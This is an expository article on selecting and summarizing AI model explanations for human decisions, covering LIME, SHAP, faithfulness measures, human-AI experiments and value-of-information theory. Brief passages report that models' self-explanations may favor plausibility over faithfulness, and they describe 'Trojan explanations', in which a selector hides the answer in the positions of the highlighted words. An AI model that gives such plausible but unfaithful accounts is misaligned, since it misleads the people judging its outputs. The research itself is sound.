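# Decision-focused summarization of model explanations

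## What are model explanations, and what does it mean to select them for a decision?

A model explanation is information a person receives about why an AI model gave a particular output. Software can produce far more of this information than a person making a decision can read. The goal of decision-focused summarization is to select and shorten it based on how it would affect the decision.

A physician must decide whether a patient should have an invasive biopsy. A model has processed the patient's chest radiograph and medical record and returned a risk score. Next to the score, the screen shows twenty numbers, each giving how much one finding raised or lowered the risk. Below them are several similar past cases. The physician has time to read three items. The three largest numbers, the obvious choice, may all concern a shadow the physician has already seen on the radiograph. A smaller number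 further down, for a drug the patient stopped taking years ago, might be the one that shows the score is wrong.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use a biopsy decision of this sort to argue that an explanation's value is how much it improves the decision. They complain that researchers mostly judge explanations by properties only weakly connected to what the explanations are for.

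In this research, an AI system usually advises and a person decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, and in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The model's accuracy is then only part of what matters, because people also have to determine when to rely on its output and when to override it (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2026). The baseline decision is the one the person would make without the explanation. The physician's baseline decision already takes the risk score into account, so an explanation has to improve on that decision.

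### Kinds of explanation

The twenty numbers on the physician's screen are a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it pushed the model's output up or down. The parts can be words in a text, patches of an image or entries in a record. Two methods of computing the scores, LIME and SHAP, come up throughout the literature.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many copies of the input with parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and the person sees at most K of them.

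*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which scores each feature using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the model's expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The scores and a baseline φ₀ add up to the model's output, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where φ₀ is the expected output before any feature is known and each remaining φ is one feature's score.

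Ribeiro et al. already considered how much a reader can take in. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis while the absence of fatigue counted against it. They point out that nobody could follow hundreds of such weights, and suggest making K, the number of features shown, as large as the user can handle. But LIME selects the features that best reproduce the model's behaviour near the case at hand, without taking the doctor's decision into account.

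Other explanations are examples. A similar example is a past case that resembles the present one and has the same prediction. A counterfactual is a case close to the present one but with a different prediction, and it can be a real case or an altered copy of the input. For the physician, a counterfactual might be a patient with nearly the same record but a slightly smaller nodule and a low risk score.

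Written rationales are explanations in ordinary prose. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes them from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. Prose can express relations that a list of scored words cannot. In Sun's fact-checking example, the most important words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but a list of them doesn't show that the support comes from the name "Rodney" appearing in both the claim and the evidence. A written rationale can state this match, and it can also state things that appear nowhere in the input.

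### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop conflating the two. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether the explanation helps a person reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision. These terms are not standardized. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) uses a similar trio of plausibility, fidelity and actionability, but fidelity there can mean agreement with source documents rather than accuracy about how the model works.

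An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the other two.

Suppose a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, writes a rationale for each prediction. The rationale will sound plausible, but nothing ensures that it reflects the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such a rationale beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who takes it for the model's reasoning. They think this may be the worst case. If the rationales are equally fluent for right and wrong predictions, they also don't help the judge tell which predictions are right.

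*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that language models' explanations of their own answers tend to favor plausibility over faithfulness, partly because training on human feedback could reward text that people like over text that describes the computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents more favorable evidence. It proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a closely related question. The observer predicts better with the explanation.

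An explanation can be faithful to a model without being meaningful to a person. Some text classifiers have two parts: a selector that picks out words, and a predictor that receives only those words and gives the answer. Researchers have accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives no other input. But the selector may determine the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the words it picks, with words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for the other. A person then sees only scattered, meaningless words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this a Trojan explanation.

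To test whether real systems allow it, they trained another classifier on only the pattern of highlights, with the words removed. For one system, this classifier recovered the decision 69% of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and 41% of the time on news topics, where guessing would give 25%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the code, but nothing in the method prevents the predictors from using it.

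*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* reports that users found technically correct explanations unintelligible. They asked for concrete examples and for explanations linked to the care context where they worked.

An explanation can improve decisions even when it is neither faithful to the model's reasoning nor convincing to the user. Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier paper shows this with a thought experiment about a heatmap, a display that colours words by their supposed importance. The heatmap marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. A user who sees commas marked will find the explanation unconvincing, distrust the answer and override it, so decisions improve although the colours have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They conclude that better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. The heatmap helps the user because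 it conveys whether the model is likely to be right, so the system producing it must have some information about that.

Even faithfulness taken alone does not have one agreed measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are easy to state. Write s for the score that the model gives to its own answer:

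- Sufficiency is s(full text) − s(highlighted words only). A small value is good, because the highlighted words were enough to support the answer.
- Comprehensiveness is s(full text) − s(text without the highlighted words). A large value is good, because the answer depended on those words.

Suppose a radiology report mentions the same tumour in two sentences, and the explanation highlights only one of them. The explanation has excellent sufficiency because that sentence alone keeps the score high, but poor comprehensiveness because deleting it barely changes the score while the other sentence remains. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, and that evaluators must justify them based on how people will use the explanation.

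### Three things one can select

A decision-focused summary is a selection from the available information or reasons, chosen for its effect on a specified decision. For example, the same patient record would give one summary for a decision about a biopsy and another for planning physiotherapy.

*Decision-Focused Summarization* (Hsu and Tan, 2021) introduced the term. Ordinary summarization software selects content based on the text alone, so a summary of medical notes may include a knee injury that doesn't help in judging the risk of pancreatic cancer. Hsu and Tan instead look for sentences that lead a predictive model to nearly the same prediction as the full text does. They call this closeness decision faithfulness. The name is misleading, because they state that they are not asking whether the model uses those sentences, and a summary can score perfectly without describing the model's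 internals.

"Selective" has its own ambiguity, because researchers use the word for selections from different things.

One option is to select from the input, so the physician would get three lines of the patient's record. Hsu and Tan's method works this way. So does the model in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026), where an algorithm sees every feature of a case and reveals at most k of them, and the person infers the rest and acts. Guo and Spiess point out that whatever the person sees is correct by construction, even if an unreliable language model chose it. Omission can still mislead. A reader they call naive takes the revealed facts at face value, while a sophisticated one also considers why the algorithm chose those facts over others.

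In this model, showing the reader another true fact can mislead them more than it helps. In Guo and Spiess's simulation on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, showing ten features chosen separately for each home led to better decisions than showing all 43 features other than the price. The simulated reader was a formula for updating beliefs, so the result is weak evidence of how much people would gain.

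Another option is to select among the model's reasons, so the physician would get three of the twenty attributions. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collect input from people on a small sample of cases, predict which features the recipient would consider relevant, and prioritize those features in the display. They took the idea from human explanation, since people rarely list every cause when they explain things to one another.

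United States law requires lenders to make this kind of selection. A notice that refuses someone credit must list the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues examine one bank's proposal for picking them, which compares lists of a fixed length by the average of a Shapley-type score. The regulation and its purposes require the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision, so a lender can't pick reasons purely for their effect on the applicant, even if that effect would be helpful.

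A system can also select the type of explanation. It might show the physician either the similar patients or the attributions, but not both. Feng and Boyd-Graber trained a model to choose combinations of explanations for different users. Lai and colleagues mention this earlier work and specify that selectivity there means choosing among sources of explanation.

The distinction matters when the attribution method is unfaithful. Three lines from the record are true of the patient however the model used them, whereas attributions are statements about the model, and selecting the best three does not correct errors introduced by the method.

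### Over-reliance and complementary performance

Over-reliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, as when a physician orders a needless biopsy because of a mistaken high score. Under-reliance is dismissing advice that is correct. Explanations should help with both, but they can also make any advice more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that participants in its experiments were more likely to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was correct.

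Lai and colleagues attribute this effect to the effort of checking. People who lack the ability or motivation to work through an explanation tend to treat its presence as a sign that the system is trustworthy, and they weigh that effort against the ease of deferring. This is a reason to expect short explanations to help, since checking three items takes less effort than checking twenty, but it is a weaker reason if the item that would have exposed the error is among the seventeen left out.

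Complementary performance means that a person with AI help does better than either the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy, and they use augmentation for the weaker result in which a person with AI help beats the unaided person. They illustrate the difference with two tasks studied by the same research team. In identifying birds from images, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, which is complementary performance. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI improved people's accuracy on the reviews, but they would have done better still by accepting its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Where law or ethics requires a person to make the decision,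 though, the improvement from 55% to 69% may matter more than whether the combination beats the AI alone.

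## Do ordinary explanations improve people's decisions?

In most experiments, people who saw an ordinary explanation made no better decisions than people who saw only the model's output. An explanation is "ordinary" here if it describes the model, as a feature attribution does, and nobody chose its contents for their effect on the decision. Explanations helped in a few tasks, mainly ones where people could use them to check the answer.

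### Why early results looked better

Some early studies could not isolate the effect of an explanation. In one, five anesthesiologists used past surgical records to judge a patient's risk of hypoxemia, or dangerously low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's risk score and a SHAP explanation than with neither. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, object that the doctors might have done just as well with the score alone.

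Other studies used models that were much more accurate than the participants. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight experiments in which explanations seemed to help, and concluded that the AI would have done better without the person in every one. The same was true of the fake hotel reviews described earlier. When the AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them defer to it more will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

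### Guessing ages from photographs

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) separated the quality of the explanation from the quality of the model in a randomized trial. In the trial, 1,058 crowdworkers guessed people's ages from photographs. Some worked alone, and others saw the model's guess. Three further groups saw the same model's guess with a saliency map, which colors an image's pixels by their supposed importance.

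The maps differed in how much they had to do with the model:

- The faithful maps came from the model that made the guesses, and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face.
- The spurious maps came from a second model. Chu and colleagues had trained it on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age, so its maps often marked the background.
- The random maps marked an area near the edge of the photograph and had no connection to any model.

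| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Model's guess and faithful map | 8.0 |
| Model's guess and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Model's guess and random map | 8.7 |

The model's guess helped, but the maps made no significant difference to accuracy. Another group saw no map, only a model with a picture and the name Pat, and that group's average error was also 8.0 years.

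With about 83 people per group, the trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, but it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.4 years, the gap between the faithful maps and the guess alone. The results on trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close a participant's guess was to the model's, are also imprecise. No map changed trust significantly, but the data are compatible with random maps moving people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's.

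Participants' comments help explain why bad maps did so little damage. Some people noticed that the random maps missed the face, but one of them went along with the model anyway because the ages sounded mostly correct. On average, participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the faithful ones.

### When the person and the AI are equally good

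Bansal and colleagues wanted a test that did not reward blindly following the AI. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. It scored 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions, where people in a pilot had scored 67%. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

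The baseline group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage for how likely the answer was to be right. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which is complementary performance because they did better than either alone. Also showing them highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant change (p = 0.24). The explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

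The averages combine two opposing effects on the beer reviews and the LSAT, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most unaided people judged those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes led participants to rely on it less.

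They also tried to fix the problem with an adaptive display, which explained only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and added the case for the next most likely answer when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence items, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Replacing the software's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand did not help either. Participants liked the hand-picked explanations better, though. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them in the adaptive display called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

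### Fraud analysts

Crowdworkers may not care much about beer reviews, so it matters whether explanations help professionals do their own jobs better. Jesus and colleagues tested this in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Three analysts accepted or declined payments to an online retailer when the risk score showed that the model was uncertain. The researchers attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explanations.

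Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, but made it more like the analysts' actual work. They cut the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, the real rate among payments sent for review, and let analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They also increased the number of payments per condition from 200 or 300 to 500, and added two conditions that showed random or irrelevant explanations.

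They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money. Accuracy gives a mistake about a pair of socks the same weight as a mistake about a laptop. Percent dollar regret (PDR) weights each mistake by the value v of the payment:

PDR = [Σ(β + δλ)v over blocked legitimate payments + Σαv over approved frauds] / Σ(1 + λ)v over all legitimate payments

Here β is the chance that blocking a legitimate payment loses the sale, and δ is the chance that it loses the customer's future business. λ is the value of that future business as a multiple of the current payment, and α is the cost per dollar of approving a fraud. A PDR of zero means the analysts made no costly mistakes.

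With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees, added any benefit over the risk score alone. They changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change removed the earlier benefit. Both experiments also had too few analysts to reliably predict how other professionals would respond. Still, the earlier positive result evidently depended on conditions that the analysts don't face at work.

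### Matching papers to reviewers

When a conference assigns reviewers to papers, software scores how well each reviewer's past work fits a paper, and a person picks from the top of the list. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 271 crowdworkers a simpler version of this task. Each participant read a summary and chose which of three news articles it described, under time pressure and with the software's scores visible. The right article always had the highest score on easy questions, but only a third of the time on hard ones, which is no better than chance.

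SHAP highlights made participants less accurate than the scores alone did. BERTSum, a program that picks out the key sentences of an article, made them slower and less accurate. Two methods the researchers designed for the task, which highlight the parts of each article that resemble details in the summary, made participants faster and more accurate. Most participants in every group thought their highlights were helpful, including the groups that the highlights had made less accurate.

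The methods that worked select parts of the input and don't explain the model at all. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Valerie Chen and Talwalkar (2023) discuss an example in which a detail about rising river levels distinguished the right article from the other two, but neither SHAP nor BERTSum highlighted it clearly. They argue that researchers should stop relying on general-purpose explanations and build information displays for particular tasks. However, the evidence comes from crowdworkers doing a stand-in task, and conference organizers choosing among real reviewers might behave differently.

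### The average over many experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues contains 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment can contribute several effect sizes.

Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table compares results with and without explanations and gives 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

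| | Effect sizes | Person with AI vs. person alone | Person with AI vs. the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanation | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without explanation | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The small differences between the two rows are not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide the work between people and AI. The data don't support going that far, because the meta-analysis records only whether an explanation was present, and so groups a SHAP plot with a proof that the reader can check. The two rows would also look alike if some kinds of explanation helped and others harmed.

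### Where explanations helped

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) sorted 29 published results by task and type of explanation. In 21 of them, people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In three more they did, but the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the benefit. The remaining five results were successes, and they involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with an AI that argued for its answers. Fok and Weld classified the explanations in all five as letting people verify the answer.

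The pattern is striking, but they fitted it to results that were already known, and some of the classifications are debatable. Bansal and colleagues, also including Weld, had listed the trivia experiment among those without complementary performance, and noted that its paper did not report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions participants saw.

### Why explanations fail

Having too much to read doesn't explain the results above very well, because most of the explanations were short. Participants in the age-guessing trial spent 5.9 seconds on each photograph with a faithful map and 5.2 seconds without one. Bansal and colleagues found no significant difference between explaining one answer and explaining two. In the matching task, directing people to an article's key sentences made them slower, while directing them to the relevant details made them faster.

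Another is that people gain too little from engaging with the explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue, as Lai and colleagues do, that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of deferring. They reject the view that over-reliance is an inevitable result of how people think. In a maze task with a simulated AI, they varied the effort and benefits of each option and found conditions in which explanations did reduce over-reliance.

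A maze fits this account because solving one can take a long search, while checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is quick. Highlighted words in a beer review don't make checking quicker in this way, since a reader still has to read the review to know whether it is positive. The account also explains why Bansal and colleagues' bonus wasn't enough, since the highlights didn't make the AI's mistakes any easier to catch, even for people with a reason to look for them.

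A third proposal is that people lack the intuition they need to make use of an explanation. Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, write f(X) for the true answer in case X and g(X) for the model's answer. Most explanations are computed from g alone. People can learn from them how the model behaves, but they also need some independent knowledge of f to spot an error. For example, a map of the dark areas that led a model to diagnose prostate cancer is useless to someone who doesn't know where the prostate is or what a tumor looks like.

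In experiments by Chen and colleagues, people agreed with the model more often when they were prevented from using their intuition, and also when the explanation matched their intuition. The researchers acknowledge that these results support their theorems only indirectly. The second result also points to a danger, because an explanation can match a person's intuition even when the model is wrong.

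A lack of intuition can't be the main reason for these failures. Everyone knows something about how age changes a face, most people can tell a good review from a bad one, and the fraud analysts were professionals. This doesn't refute the theory, which claims only that intuition is necessary. But knowing about faces doesn't help participants tell whether the model's guess is three years off or twenty, because a map that marks the eyes looks equally sensible in both cases. Of the three proposals, the cost-benefit account fits the results best, because it explains both the failures and the success with mazes.

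### Evidence from generative AI

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments published by mid-2023, mostly with models that chose among fixed answers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since used AI agents to find and analyze experiments with generative AI. As of October 2026, its collection has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. The overall result is similar, with people using AI outperforming people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people using AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

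Compared with working alone, people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This could mean that fluent written explanations help where highlighted words did not. But the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

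The same data also allow a less encouraging reading, because people gained more from AI when the AI alone was better than they were. Explanations could increase the gain over working alone by persuading people to accept a stronger model's answers, without making anyone better at noticing errors. To tell whether this is happening, experimenters would have to hold the AI's answers fixed, vary only the explanation, and report accuracy separately for the cases where the AI was wrong.

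## When is a piece of information worth showing?

A piece of information is worth showing if a person can expect it to improve their decision enough to justify the time and effort of reading it. We can use decision theory to calculate the improvement for an ideal reader, but most explanations can help only because people are not ideal readers.

### The value of information

The calculation needs a description of the decision:

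- The actions are the options open to the person. The physician can order a biopsy or not.
- The state is the unknown fact that determines which action is best. Here, the patient either has the disease or doesn't.
- The utility u(a, s) is a number for how good action a is when the state is s.
- The prior is the probability of each state before the person learns anything about the case.

A signal is anything the person might see before acting, such as a test result, a risk score or an explanation. After seeing a particular signal v, an ideal agent updates the prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score over everything that the signal V might show is the rational agent benchmark:

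R(V) = E_v [ max_a E_s[ u(a, s) | v ] ]

Without the signal, the agent must choose the same action in every case, and its best expected score is R(∅) = max_a E_s[u(a, s)]. The value of information is R(V) − R(∅), the difference between the scores with and without the signal. For an ideal agent this is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the signal. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the signal shows.

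*Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984) explains how to value information. In its example, a company bids for a construction contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and a clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest competing bid.

Suppose the work would cost the company $80 million, and the lowest competing bid is equally likely to be $100 million or $120 million. Without the clairvoyant, the company can expect a profit of about $20 million, either by bidding just under $100 million and always winning or by bidding just under $120 million and winning half the time. If the clairvoyant reveals the lowest competing bid, the company can bid just under it and make about $20 million or $40 million, an average of $30 million. The company should pay at most $10 million for the information, and nothing if it would submit the same bid whatever it learned.

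### The biopsy decision

Guo and colleagues give a biopsy a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not doing a biopsy has a fixed utility between 0 and 1, which they set at 0.5 for their demonstration. The expected utility of a biopsy is then the probability of disease, so the physician should order one when that probability is above 0.5. If the prior probability of disease is 0.3, the best choice without further information is no biopsy, with a utility of 0.5.

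Suppose signal A moves the physician's belief to 0.45 or 0.15, with equal probability. A is informative, since the disease is three times as likely in the first case as in the second. But both beliefs are below 0.5, so the physician never orders a biopsy, and A is worth 0.

Signal B moves the belief to 0.8 with a chance of 0.25, and otherwise to about 0.133. In the first case the physician orders a biopsy, which has an expected utility of 0.8. The value of B is

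0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.075

For comparison, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest radiographs to estimate that all the available information about a patient was worth about 0.12 in a decision of this form. They used cardiac dysfunction, as indicated by blood tests, in place of the disease, so the number is only an illustration.

A signal that is worthless for one decision can be valuable for another. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Being caught in the rain without one scores −100, carrying one on a dry day scores −50, and the other two outcomes score 0, so taking the umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose a forecast moves the chance of rain from 0.3 to either 0.45 or 0.15, as signal A does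 for the disease. The person now takes the umbrella when the chance is 0.45, and the average score rises from −30 to −21.25.

Nobody can value a piece of information without first specifying the decision, and this may be the hardest step in practice. Howard and Matheson write that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into finding and formulating the right problem. Guo and colleagues mention that doctors penalize a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients, which would move the threshold away from 0.5.

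They also offer a partial solution for when the utilities are uncertain. For a yes-or-no state, if one signal does at least as well as another at every possible threshold, it is at least as good for every decision about that state. Signal B passes this test against A because both beliefs that A can produce lie between the two that B can produce. For many pairs, neither signal passes the test against the other, and the choice then depends on the utilities.

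### Why items can't be valued one at a time

The value of an item depends on what else the person sees, so building a summary from the items with the highest individual values can fail badly.

Suppose the physician sees two signals like A, each worth 0 alone. The signals are independent given the disease state, meaning that once we know whether the patient has the disease, one result doesn't help predict the other. A positive result from A has a probability of 0.75 in a patient with the disease and about 0.393 in a healthy one, a ratio of about 1.91. Two positive results multiply the odds of disease by this ratio twice, from 0.43 to about 1.56. This raises the physician's belief to about 0.61, which is enough for a biopsy. Two positives occur in about 27.7% of patients, so the pair is worth 0.277 × (0.61 − 0.5), or about 0.030.

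The table gives the value of several selections, assuming that all the signals are independent given the disease.

| What the physician sees | Value of information |
|---|---|
| One signal like A | 0 |
| Two signals like A | 0.030 |
| B | 0.075 |
| B and one signal like A | 0.075 |
| B and two signals like A | 0.078 |

The two A signals add 0.030 when the physician has no other information, but only 0.003 when the physician also has B. Once the physician has B, the A signals change the decision only if B is positive and both A signals are negative.

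A program that adds one item at a time would find that neither A signal is worth anything on its own, and could stop there. It can also go wrong by starting with a different item. Suppose the screen has room for two items, and the program can choose from the two A signals and signal C, which raises the belief to 0.6 in one patient out of ten and is worth 0.01. The program picks C first. Adding one of the A signals then brings the total to about 0.015, half of what the two A signals would have provided together.

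*The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* reports that, in a large proportion of decision problems, the value of perfect information about several uncertainties together is not even approximately the sum of their separate values. In *Informational Substitutes* (2017), Chen and Waggoner call signals substitutes when they have diminishing marginal value, like two reports of the same finding, and complements when they are worth more together, like a coded message and its key. When the items are substitutes, suitable methods that add one item at a time can come close to the best selection. There is no such assurance for complements, and searching every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows, with twenty attributions already containing 1,140 sets of three.

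Some useful explanations complement the prediction. A note that a model performs poorly on patients with pacemakers doesn't on its own help a physician diagnose anyone, but it could change the decision when combined with a risk score for a patient who has a pacemaker.

### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

Software usually computes an explanation, such as a set of SHAP scores, from the model's input and output. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal agent who already has the input and the prediction. If X is the input, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, their Proposition 1 states that

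R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If you can produce one signal from another without any further knowledge of the state, the new signal can't be worth more than the old one for any decision. Economists call the new signal a garbling of the old one. Guo and colleagues apply the theorem in both directions. Anyone who has X and Ŷ can produce Z by running the explanation software, so adding Z can't raise the ideal agent's score. Adding Z can't lower the score either, because the agent can discard it, so the two scores must be equal.

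By the same reasoning, if the physician can see everything the model uses, an ideal agent in the physician's place gains nothing from the predicted risk score.

This result is a weaker argument against explanations than it may seem, because the ideal agent knows exactly how every possible patient record relates to the disease. Suppose a language model writes that a certain drug can cause shadows on a radiograph. The patient's record doesn't contain this fact, but the ideal agent already takes it into account, so the sentence has no value under the theorem. It could still teach something important to a physician who didn't know about the drug's effect.

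The theorem also requires the agent to have the whole input. If the model used a blood test that the physician can't see, an explanation that mentions the test gives the physician new information about the patient. The same is true if the software retrieves something from outside the input, such as a scan from another hospital.

### How explanations help people with limits

If an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent, it can only help a person by making up for something they fail to do with the information they already have. Guo and colleagues describe several such failures.

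A misinformed agent effectively receives a noisy version of the input, like a physician who reads a radiograph imperfectly. An explanation can help the physician if its relation to the disease is easier to learn than the radiograph's. Guo and colleagues think people who present explanations implicitly assume that it is easier.

A misoptimizing agent has the right beliefs but doesn't always act on them. Guo and colleagues model this with a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without guaranteeing them. Under the rule's simplest form, a physician who believes the probability of disease is 0.8 would order a biopsy only 57% of the time. An explanation can help this agent estimate how likely the prediction is to be correct and weigh it accordingly. One shortcut is to check whether the features in a LIME or SHAP explanation match the agent's own understanding of the case, but as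 described earlier, an explanation can match a person's intuition when the model is wrong.

An uninformed agent knows nothing about how the input or the prediction relates to the state. The agent therefore has no basis for judging an explanation, and can benefit only if the explanation directly gives information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Guo and colleagues describe mathematically how explanations could help, but they don't claim to have measured how common each failure is. They show that the same explanation can suit one person and not another. For example, a physician who misreads radiographs needs help reading them, but one who reads them well and acts inconsistently needs help deciding how much weight to give the score.

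### The cost of attention

For an ideal agent, more information never hurts. A person has to spend time reading it, and may miss the important part.

In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), Horvitz and Barry included this drawback in the calculation. They worked on displays for engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, the engineers had to decide quickly whether to keep it running. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The engineers' main screen showed data on two large engines and three banks of smaller thrusters at once, and they could open other screens during a problem.

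The Vista project began with a prototype. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes how the prototype's successor, Vista-II, brought the methods to a workstation. Vista-II went into service in 1993. It estimated the probability of each possible fault, including sensor faults, and ranked the available actions by expected utility.

Horvitz and Barry then proposed a measure for deciding which readings to show, the expected value of revealed information (EVRI). It differs from Howard's measure because the software has already seen the readings and only the engineer has not. If the screen shows the evidence E, the value of adding e is

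EVRI = eu(best action given E and e) − eu(best action given E)

The engineer is assumed to choose well given what is on the screen, but the software calculates both expected utilities from all the evidence it has. EVRI is zero if the additional reading doesn't change the engineer's action.

This formula can give a negative value even when the reading is true. Suppose signal B is positive for a patient and would raise the physician's belief to 0.8, but the rest of the record brings the probability down to 0.4. Showing B alone leads to a biopsy with an expected utility of 0.4, when doing nothing would have been worth 0.5, so its EVRI is −0.1.

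To account for the attention that reading takes, Horvitz and Barry make utility depend on the time t at which the engineer acts, and make t depend on how much there is to read. The net value of showing an extra reading is the benefit of a better action minus the loss from a later one. In the biopsy example, if reading each item lowers utility by a fixed 0.005, showing B alone has a net value of 0.070. Showing it with both A signals has a net value of only 0.063, because reading the two extra items lowers utility by 0.010 and the better decision raises it by only 0.003.

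Searching all combinations of readings was too slow for general use, so Horvitz and Barry suggested faster methods. The software could keep a core display on the screen and add a group of related readings only when it would change the action. It could leave everything visible and highlight the few most valuable readings. It could also look for the smallest set of readings that leads to the same action as the full evidence. This last idea is close to the decision faithfulness that Hsu and Tan proposed much later, but the Shuttle method preserves the best action rather than a model's prediction.

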